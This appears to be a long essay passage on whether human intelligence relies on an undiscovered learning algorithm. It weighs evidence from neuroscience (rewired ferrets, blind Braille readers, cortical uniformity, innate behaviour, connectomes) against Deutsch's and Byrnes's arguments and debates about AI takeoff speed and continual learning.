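Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, so the experimenters could present a light to either one. They trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, presenting the light only to the normal hemisphere. When they then presented it to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. If activity in the auditory cortex always meant sound to the ferrets, they should have gone the other way.

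Some visual fibres on the rewired side still reached their usual targets, so the team destroyed the visual thalamus there. The ferrets still responded to the light. After the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light, though they still responded to sounds through the intact hemisphere. The ferrets could also tell broad stripes from narrow ones through the rewired pathway, but less sharply than with normal vision. Where some hearing survived in rewired cortex, it worked less well, according to a page from Pallas's laboratory at Georgia State University.

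In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë mention sceptics who accept that the area's function changed but doubt that the animal's experience did. For a question about learning, the change in function is enough. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) quotes the neuroscientist Nicholas Swindale, who asked whether the different kinds of sensory processing might all come from a "general purpose learning algorithm".

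If sensory areas do share a learning algorithm, the part that forms their detectors may not be very unusual. In 2011 Andrew Saxe, Andrew Ng and colleagues gave images, sounds and touch data to several simple programs that find regularities without labels or rewards. The same programs developed detectors like those in the visual, auditory and touch cortex, and these detectors changed with altered input much as animals' cells do when experimenters alter what the animals sense. The ferret experiments are good evidence that sensory areas share a learning algorithm, but they reveal little about which one, because several known algorithms pass a similar test.

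### Blind readers of Braille

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned blind people as they read Braille and found activity in the primary visual cortex. In sighted people, touch tasks made the visual cortex less active. The activity in blind readers could have been a side effect, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. People blind from an early age made more reading errors and reported missing or extra dots, as Hurley and Noë recount, while the same pulses did not affect touch in sighted people. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, although she could still feel the dots.

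In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt that the visual cortex had become a touch area. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch cortex did, which would be strange if the touch cortex was still doing its usual job. A later experiment found that pulses over the visual cortex also interfered with the processing of word meanings, so they may have disrupted language rather than touch. The pulses can also spread to other areas.

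Newer work suggests that blindness strengthens connections that everyone has. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness*, published in January 2026, timed the brain's response to sounds in people who lost their sight late. Activity appeared in the thalamus after 20 milliseconds, in the primary auditory cortex after 38 and in the primary visual cortex after about 50. The short delay between the two cortical areas suggests a direct link between them. Earlier modelling of brain scans had found the same route in sighted people, but weaker. The route may differ in people who have never seen.

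### One circuit, copied

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one circuit. The neocortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick, usually with six layers, and cells stacked above one another tend to respond to similar things. Mountcastle thought the basic unit was a minicolumn of roughly a hundred neurons, and that many minicolumns together formed a larger column. On his account, areas differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go, so the visual cortex processes vision because it receives input from the eyes.

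Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, built a theory of intelligence on this proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that the human neocortex grew too quickly for evolution to produce a new circuit for each new ability, and that people are good at things like programming, for which no special circuit could have evolved. Copying an old circuit is much easier, since genes such as *ARHGAP11B* can do it by producing more of the same cells.

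Hawkins estimates that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns. He thinks each one learns models of whole objects by tracking where a moving fingertip or patch of retina is on the object, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty, a program built from copies of one such module, on simulated household objects. It recognised the objects and their orientations, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones, which standard networks do badly. This shows that copies of one module can learn quickly about shapes, but whether they could learn algebra is an open question.

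People on both sides of the dispute cite the uniformity of the cortex. Those who think an algorithm is missing take it to mean that there is a single algorithm to find. In a 2013 conversation with Amodei, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky called it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing. He inferred that a machine that saw the way humans do would be much more likely to generalise to other tasks than one that achieved vision differently. Byrnes's theory of the cortex also starts from this uniformity.

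Mice have the circuit too, which is an important fact for those who think scale is enough. It fits Cannell's view that humans owe their lead to extra neurons and language. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi that uniquely human intelligence arose from a greater capacity for information. Even Zador, who thinks most animal behaviour is innate, sees no evidence in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human brain uses any principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

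These readings are compatible, because evolution could have produced a remarkable algorithm in small early mammals a hundred million years ago and then scaled it up. The disagreement is over whether gradient descent on an artificial network is already a fair substitute for that algorithm, which experiments on ferrets cannot determine.

### What the cortex keeps

Makin and Krakauer argue against the idea that a patch of cortex can take on an entirely new job. They would accept that it had done so if it received a new input, performed a computation that it doesn't perform in normal animals, and affected behaviour by doing so. The ferrets come close to meeting these criteria. The new computation was the orientation map, but the animals didn't need it for the behavioural test, which only required them to detect a light. Telling broad stripes from narrow ones, which Makin and Krakauer say little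 about, requires more than detection but doesn't require an orientation map either. They think the auditory cortex applied a generic operation to a new input.

A brain area can keep its function but change the sense it uses, as deaf cats show. In hearing cats, one of the higher auditory areas helps to locate sounds. When researchers temporarily switched this area off by chilling it in three cats deafened soon after birth, the cats could no longer locate lights on the opposite side. Hearing cats still could when the same area was chilled. Chilling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, and chilling a visual area stopped both groups from locating the lights. Similarly, an area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to body parts they touch.

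Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as twelve who had been blind from birth, and the children could see something immediately and even fell for some visual illusions. This would be surprising if their visual cortex had switched to other functions, unless some light had been getting through the cataracts. Babies who have strokes around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities, although their brains are at their most adaptable. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left hemisphere, but they use the mirror-image areas on the right, which already handle some language in most people.

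This is a strong case against the idea that any piece of cortex can do anything, but a weaker one against a shared algorithm. If the auditory cortex handled vision without learning a new kind of computation, it must already have been doing something general. Makin and Krakauer quote Sur's group drawing nearly this conclusion. They ask whether the result would have been the same if the surgeons had sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, and nobody knows. Marina Bedny has argued that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to grammar and arithmetic. That would extend the uniformity well beyond the senses, but Makin and Krakauer think the experiments have too many other explanations.

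The anatomy is also less uniform than Mountcastle suggested. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into dozens of areas based on how their cells looked under a microscope. The fourth layer, which receives most signals from the thalamus, is thick in the primary visual cortex and almost absent from the motor cortex. In 1980 A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted about 110 neurons beneath every tiny patch of cortex they sampled in several species, except in the visual cortex of primates, which had more than twice as many. In 2008 Herculano-Houzel's group found that the number beneath a square millimetre varies threefold among primate species. Changing the input doesn't erase all such differences. The auditory thalamus of the rewired ferrets kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to the review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex*.

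None of this rules out a common procedure with different settings, just as engineers train networks of different shapes by the same gradient descent. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in eight areas of the human cortex and found the same broad classes of cells in all of them, in different proportions. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues combined recordings from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with a map of its connections, and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect with each other, both within and between areas. Artificial networks they trained on a simple task developed a similar pattern. The mouse recordings covered only visual areas, though, so the pattern may not extend to the rest of the cortex.

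### Abilities present at birth

Zador argues that no learning algorithm can explain most of what animals do. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig long, elaborate burrows and others dig simple ones, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. Zador also gives an evolutionary reason for innate behavior. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the rival unless learning eventually takes the rival to a higher level.

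An animal could still learn a lot before birth, since waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and could serve as practice images. A 2024 study tested whether such practice is needed by silencing the neurons of zebrafish larvae with an anaesthetic while their brains developed. Once the drug wore off, the larvae's visual circuits worked and they could follow moving patterns. This suggests that genes can build working vision without practice, at least in zebrafish.

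Most of these abilities depend on the spinal cord, the brainstem and other old structures, which nobody claims are uniform. They show that the brain is not blank at birth, but they are compatible with a general cortex. Faces are a better test because primates have cortical areas devoted to them. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in a 2017 study by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas, and they looked at hands more than at faces. This suggests that the cortex needs experience to develop a face area, even if an innate bias normally directs the eyes toward faces.

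The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a few expectations about objects: that they hold together, move on continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, assuming they look longer at surprising ones. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backward like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped where the hidden box should have blocked it, and sometimes it swung all the way down as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, so they apparently expected the box to still be there.

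By five months, however, infants have had a long time to watch objects, and some critics think they look longer at such events because of simpler visual differences. Newborns do worse on some related tests. When a moving rod is partly hidden behind a block, four-month-olds treat the two visible ends as one rod, while newborns usually do not. Newly hatched chicks provide stronger evidence for innate knowledge, since experimenters can control everything they see. Justin Wood reported in 2013 that chicks raised with a single virtual object could recognise it from angles they had never seen. The chicks had seen that object for days, so they were learning too, but from very little variety.

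### What the genome can specify

Cannell's comparison of genome and synapses understates how much information a wiring list would need. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities and so worth two bits. To list the brain's connections, the genome would have to state which neuron lies at the far end of each synapse. Choosing one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits, so the list for all 100 trillion synapses would take up

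10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of the human brain's connections would take nearly 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. Only about 8 percent of the genome shows signs that natural selection preserves it, which leaves some 500 million bits to specify the whole body. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and around 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take under 60,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million.

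Like Cannell, Zador concludes that the genome must encode compressed rules instead, and he calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can specify many connections. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and chemical gradients across the retina and its targets guide each one to roughly its proper place. Sur's group later found that the auditory thalamus in mice also has such a gradient, and that redirected fibres from the eye use it. The orderly visual map in rewired animals therefore comes partly from genes and partly from experience.

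The bottleneck rules out only arbitrary wiring, though it is often taken to mean that brains must learn nearly everything. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a small genome can encode. They gave every unit in a large network a short label and used a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to compute each connection's strength from the labels of the two units it joined. They trained the small network so that the large one would do well as soon as it was built. They could compress the large network by several orders of magnitude, and it sometimes performed almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained network. For harder problems, it also adapted better to new tasks. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) describes a similar method that adjusts rules about which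 kinds of neuron connect, rather than individual weights, and also reached high accuracy on standard tests.

These experiments show how innate structure could account for a child's sample efficiency. Evolution may already have produced much of what a child would otherwise have to learn, and encoded it in wiring rules. If so, a fair comparison with a machine would have to count some of evolution as part of the child's training. The experiments don't show how much of human intelligence is innate, because the tasks were small, such as recognising images.

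### Function from wiring alone

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. If innate wiring produces much of an animal's behavior, a simulation built from a connectome should produce sensible activity without any training. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. They made every neuron follow the same simple rule and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the map. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct.

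The map came from an adult with a lifetime of experience, but the main connections are very similar from one fly to another, so most of this wiring is probably innate. The behaviours, feeding and grooming, are also simple. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's motion vision in the same year, but their network needed some training. They fixed its connections according to the map and used gradient descent to set a few hundred unknown properties of cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in videos. Its neurons then responded much like real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

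Knowing how neurons are connected is often not enough to predict their activity. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in *C. elegans* and found that signals spread differently from predictions based on its connectome, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar built pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but different cell properties, and trained one to copy the activity of the other. The copy often behaved quite differently from the original until they also gave it recordings from a small number of the original's neurons.

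No one has yet mapped all the connections in a whole mammalian brain. The closest evidence for human tissue comes from organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons in organoids fire in repeating sequences, much like those in slices of newborn mouse cortex, although an organoid has never received a signal from a sense organ. Some order in the timing of cortical activity is therefore innate. The recordings provide no evidence that the sequences carry any knowledge of the world.

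Even within the fly's brain, some wiring is innately specified more precisely than the rest. The circuits for feeding and motion are nearly the same in every fly. But in the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict food or danger, Sophie Caron and colleagues found in 2013 that each neuron receives a largely random selection of smell inputs. Experience then adjusts the neurons' outgoing connections. In this region, the fly inherits a general layout and a way of changing it, but very little about particular smells.

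## Two proposals for an algorithm not yet found

The experiments on rewired ferrets are good evidence that the cortex has a general way of learning, but they don't show what it is. David Deutsch and Steven Byrnes think that human intelligence depends on an algorithm nobody has discovered. Deutsch argues from the theory of computation and says very little about neurons. Byrnes starts from brain anatomy and names the parts he thinks run the algorithm.

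### Deutsch's argument from universality

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation any other machine could, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch extended the idea to physics in 1985, arguing that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical object, including a brain, as accurately as anyone likes. An accurate simulation of someone's brain would be a program for general intelligence, so at least one such program must exist.

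Deutsch next argues that the brain is a universal computer, limited only by its speed and memory. People can extend both with other machines, so he thinks humans can understand anything that any other mind can. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him to defend this in the interview *David Deutsch*, he said that the astronomer Martin Rees disagrees and suspects that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that even if some idea, or love, needed a special piece of brain, that piece could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so someone born without the piece could use the device instead.

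If hardware matters only for speed and memory, whatever sets humans apart must be a program. Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that this program creates explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. For example, someone watching an elder make fire sees him cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy him, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. A program that only adjusts its confidence in explanations it already has, as Bayesian statistics does, could not create a new one.

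Deutsch finally argues that no behavioural test can replace an understanding of how a generally intelligent program works, and that researchers will have to give up training programs to meet a testable objective. Engineers can train a chess program by measuring how often it wins, because winning is a fixed goal. A generally intelligent player might prefer an interesting game to winning, invent a different game, or refuse to play, so no list of correct outputs defines such a program. He thinks early humans could create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years but used the ability almost entirely to copy their elders, because their societies suppressed anything new. A test that counted inventions would have missed this ability.

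The first two steps are plausible but don't decide between scale and a special algorithm. Like the universal approximation theorem, they show that something exists but not how to find it. A large trained network also runs on a universal computer, so it could already be running the program that Deutsch is looking for. His case against scale depends on the claim that training toward a fixed objective cannot produce a creator of explanations.

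Evolution is a problem for that claim. Natural selection favours only reproduction, and it produced human minds. Deutsch considers repeating the process with simulated apes, and objects that it would cause vast suffering, not that it would fail. He also wrote in 2019 that developers had made AI more capable only by narrowing what it could consider. That was a fair description of chess engines, but language models became more capable when developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written.

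### Apes, cats and twins

Deutsch told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone changed its brain, neuron by neuron, to hold the program from a human mind. Apes have less memory, but he doesn't think that would prevent it, because people use only part of their memory at any time. For example, he was not using his knowledge of driving or the piano during the interview. He said the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would trap a person in a deficient brain.

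This view is the opposite of explaining intelligence by neuron counts, but those counts could matter more than Deutsch suggests. Extra neurons would be expected to provide speed and memory, and nobody knows how many cortical neurons the program needs. If it needs 10 billion, more than a chimpanzee has but fewer than a human, then apes had too few neurons to do science, even if Deutsch is right about the program.

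Patel then described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to make a guess and test it. Deutsch attributes the behaviour to sophisticated inborn programs. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that exact pattern of trees before, but its genes supply rules that turn whatever it sees into suitable movements. A dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no rule for briefly making things worse to get out. Deutsch may be right, but rules flexible enough to cover door handles are hard to distinguish from a limited ability to guess. He needs a sharp distinction, and he has ruled out using behavioural tests to draw it.

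Differences between people are harder for Deutsch to explain. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that hardware explains only cases such as brain damage. He said the others lack knowledge, live in a different intellectual culture, or aren't motivated enough to learn. To illustrate the role of motivation, he described a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work, and relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

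Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that adults might treat the twins alike, perhaps without noticing, because of some feature of their appearance. This is possible, but the psychologist Nancy Segal tested a similar idea by studying unrelated people who look alike, and found that their personalities were no more similar than would be expected by chance. She did not test their IQs. Deutsch's better defence is that genes can influence software too, for instance by making a child more curious, so heritability does not contradict his theory. But if any failure to learn can be explained by a lack of interest, it is hard to see what evidence about people could count against the theory.

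Patel also brought up AlphaZero, a program that began with an untrained network and mastered Go by playing against itself. Deutsch accepted that this could work for chess, but not for most of the economy, where value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. AI's mathematical results of 2026 make that distinction harder to defend, though mathematics resembles chess in that a program can check a proof, much as it can check a win.

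### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes, a physicist by training, divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, about 96 percent by volume, includes the cortex and the cerebellum. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that at birth its connections are about as useful as the random weights of an untrained network. The smaller part, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains innate circuits for drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the desire for approval. These older regions hold very little knowledge about the world, but they supply the rewards that steer what the rest of the brain learns.

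His theory allows for a lot of innate structure, including the learning algorithm, the brain's rough layout and the drives. It fits the experiment on monkeys raised without seeing faces, since an innate bias in the brainstem could direct the eyes and the cortex could learn the rest. Infants' expectations about hidden objects fit the theory less well, unless five months is long enough to learn them.

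Byrnes thinks that people plan by a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning. An actor-critic system has two parts that learn together. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. After each step, the system calculates how wrong the critic was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the reward the critic predicted before the step, r is the reward that arrived during it, V(s′) is the new prediction, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose a child walks toward the kitchen expecting 2 units of reward, then smells a cake and expects 5. No reward has arrived yet, so with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Because the error is positive, the critic raises its prediction for walking to the kitchen and the actor becomes more likely to walk there again.

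In Byrnes's version, the actor chooses thoughts as well as movements. The cortex learns a world model by predicting sensory input, and uses the model to imagine a plan. The critic rates the plan, so the person can keep or drop it before trying it, even if it uses an idea they formed a minute ago. This would be one way to build the planner that Ruthenis thinks animals lack.

Good evidence for the critic's error signal comes from the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded neurons that release dopamine in monkeys receiving sips of juice. The neurons behaved as δ does in the equation. At first they fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and they went quiet if the juice then failed to arrive.

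Deutsch would object that external rewards damage creative thought. Byrnes thinks people are never free of reward, because even a hunger striker's desire for freedom grows out of innate drives, which compete with the drive to eat. So they can't both be right about what the missing algorithm is like.

Byrnes thinks the missing piece is how the cortex builds its world model, not actor-critic methods, which engineers have used for decades. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six layers do, and that simulations based on these theories are unimpressive. He argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did science and ran companies.

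This inference is weaker than it looks. Most large networks today learn by backpropagation, a way of calculating changes to the weights. It became well known in 1986 but produced mostly modest results until about 2012, when researchers had enough data and computing power. A correct theory of the cortex could be in the same position now. Byrnes can dismiss this possibility only if the cortex's algorithm needs very little computation. Much of his case therefore depends on his estimate of how much it needs.

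A reader of the essay also objected that the cortex might use a familiar algorithm in a form nobody recognises, and quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another possibility is that the cortex does roughly what a language model does, and that today's models instead lack something like the brain's older regions.

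Byrnes points out that children can invent languages, as deaf pupils in Nicaragua did, while a language model trained without any text would never start producing grammar. But such a model would also have no one to talk to and nothing to talk about. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained groups of simulated agents to cooperate on simple tasks, and the agents developed a small code in which combinations of symbols had consistent meanings. The code was far simpler than a sign language, but the result shows that part of the difference between the children and the language model lies in the task rather than the learning algorithm.

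Byrnes's appeal to the cortex's uniformity suggests that other mammals share its algorithm. If they do, the algorithm cannot be what separates humans from mice. Byrnes could still be right that machines lack something important, but he would need to explain the gap between humans and other mammals by extra neurons, different drives or culture, much as Cannell does. Deutsch, by contrast, must explain how a program unique to humans appeared within a few million years.

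### One graphics card and thirty person-years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that an AI built on the brain's algorithm could start from random weights and learn everything a human adult knows how to do, using roughly one consumer gaming graphics card. He also expects it to need 1,000 times less computation than developers used to train language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²².

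A fast gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would take about six years to reach 2 × 10²². Ten of the data-centre chips that were standard in 2023, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, could do it in a little over three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks, so his figures are roughly consistent.

They are low compared with most estimates for the brain. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reviewed methods for estimating how much computation would match the brain's, and judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so the computation Byrnes allows for a whole childhood comes to about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Memory is a bigger problem. A top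 gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes, or one byte for every 3,000 synapses in a human brain. Byrnes must therefore assume that a compact program can do without almost all the detail in those synapses, or that most of them store nothing important, and nobody has shown whether either is true.

Byrnes also estimates that it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the new approach seems irrelevant to superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario, AI developers need millions of person-years to make the same progress. Byrnes's estimate is lower partly because he thinks the algorithm is simple, so little remains to add once it works. Engineers can then give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it. If they get stuck, they can consult the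 some 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already published on the details of the brain.

He compares the process to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled player but needed little extra work to go far beyond it. One commenter replied that games are weak evidence for a sudden leap. Chess programs were beating amateurs in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The commenter estimated that even AlphaZero's type of program would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, yet turning that core into today's systems took years.

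Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might find five, build something moderately clever and spend years finding the rest. A third replied that people who copy a finished machine can find its parts in the wrong order. If they copy a steam engine piece by piece, for example, they may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

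In his reply, Byrnes counts only the work that remains after the new approach does something impressive that language models cannot do, and he thinks researchers will be nearly finished by then. This makes the estimate more plausible but less informative. As language models improve, a rival has to be closer to complete before anyone finds it impressive, so the remaining work shrinks even if the total stays the same. The thirty person-years could follow decades of slow progress that few people noticed.

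### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that progress in AI will be fairly continuous. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful. If many people are trying, someone builds the worse version first. By this reasoning, companies spending billions of dollars on AI would already have found and used much of a powerful new algorithm.

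Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. People could have put wheels on suitcases decades before they did. He also points to causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework, and to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize.

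Suitcases are weak evidence because nobody was spending billions on developing them. The chain reaction is a better comparison. Physicists could not pursue it seriously until they had discovered fission, and progress in AI could likewise depend on a discovery about the brain. The Riemann hypothesis now supports both sides. It went unproved for 167 years, so a valuable result can stay out of reach for a long time. But AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so perhaps AI could also find the missing algorithm.

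Byrnes doubts this. He expects language models to help about as much as search engines and programming tools have, and some evidence so far supports him. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records for seven problems where people compete to find better algorithms, including file compression, chess and the training of small networks. Language models contributed to two of the seven, but progress did not clearly speed up in any of them, whereas mathematical discovery did speed up. However, these contests reward improvements to known methods, so they measure only part of what finding a new kind of learning algorithm would require.

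Even if language models need replacing, a replacement might come soon. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things will last about as long again as they already have. Under this rule, a situation that has lasted t years has a w/(t + w) chance of ending within the next w years. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. An advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years. Companies already have huge data centres, so they could scale up the new method quickly.

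The calculation is a useful reply to people who assume that needing a new idea puts general intelligence beyond our lifetimes. It is not much use as a forecast, because the only fact about AI it uses is a date, and choosing a different date changes the answer. An advance as important as the transformer might also not be the one that general intelligence requires. Byrnes's own guess in 2025, made without much confidence, was 5 to 25 years.

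Alexander also expects a new method to continue from wherever language models stop improving, at about the same rate. Companies would have little reason to bet on one before then. He differs most sharply here from Byrnes, who expects a small group to leap ahead with a method that most of the industry has ignored.

### Learning that continues after training

Byrnes's most specific criticism of language models concerns continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training. Companies normally fix a model's weights before they release it. The model can read new material in its input, but it loses that material when the conversation ends unless something saves it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Training a model on new material alone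 tends to make it worse at what it learned before, so developers mix in the old material or retrain from the start, which is slow and expensive.

Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), argues that longer inputs and better notes can't replace continual learning. No set of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise she would develop over twenty years in a profession. A longer input would not turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5. He wants a system that can form new ways of thinking and build on them without examples to copy.

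He supports this with a thought experiment. A simple reinforcement learner starts with random weights and plays the video game *Breakout* a million times, changing its weights as it improves. A second network, similar to a language model, trains on every move and learns to predict the next one. Engineers then freeze the second network's weights and have it continue as the learner would. To keep imitating the learner, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the learner's weights without changing its own. An ideal predictor with unlimited computation could do this, but Byrnes thinks no practical network can. He believes a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process of building an unfamiliar field over years.

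One critic pointed to in-context learning and asked whether it might approximate ideal statistical reasoning well enough. Byrnes replied that reasoning can only choose among hypotheses the network can represent, and that the right ones would be far outside its range. Another critic suggested attaching a database, so that a model told someone's favourite colour could look it up years later. Byrnes does not count this, because the model gains a fact but no new way of thinking. The critic thought this distinction arbitrary, since a database could also hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet.

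Researchers could test that last disagreement. Byrnes says that if engineers gave a language model a giant textbook on a truly new science, it could not understand, criticise or extend the subject without changing its weights. The closest published result gives the critics some support. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But learning to translate a new language is much easier than learning a new science, because translation uses concepts the model already has.

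A more direct answer is to change the weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI described Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of adjustments to a language model's weights. The model can then use the document without keeping it in its input. Byrnes does not think this is real continual learning either, and so far he is right, because the method stores a document's contents rather than building up expertise over years.

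A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the obstacle was economic. Reinforcement learning already changes a model's weights, but developers stop this training before release. They also replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version. If progress from larger models slowed, companies would have a stronger reason to solve the problem.

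Byrnes is probably right that a frozen network can't imitate years of learning, but this is a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suppose. He says in the same essay that it doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence. A company could build a loop that collects a model's experience and trains it further, and Byrnes says the learning would then come from the loop. He also believes that no such loop will turn a language model into a real continual learner. He hasn't argued in detail for that belief, which is the one that would separate language models from general intelligence.

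### What Byrnes has said as agents improved

In early 2026 the podcast host Liron Shapira asked Byrnes about coding agents, which were by then completing tasks that took programmers hours. Byrnes admitted that language models could do more than he would have guessed, and he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau". He said they might keep improving but always remain worse than people in certain respects, just as chess engines keep getting better at chess without getting better at anything else. He expects language models to struggle most where they have no examples to follow, either from the internet or from data a company has specially commissioned.

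He explained the reasoning in July, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He distinguishes what models learn by predicting human text from what they learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. He calculates that even if half of the computation goes to reinforcement learning, it may supply only 0.01 percent of the information the model gains. This is because a model gets a correction at every word when it predicts text, but may get only a single mark of right or wrong after a long attempt at a problem.

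His made-up example begins with random output, which might solve a problem once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Learning from text raises the rate to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 percent. Each doubling of the success rate counts as one bit, so text contributes log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and reinforcement learning log₂(900), or about 10. Reinforcement learning makes the model useful, but text accounts for most of the improvement in bits.

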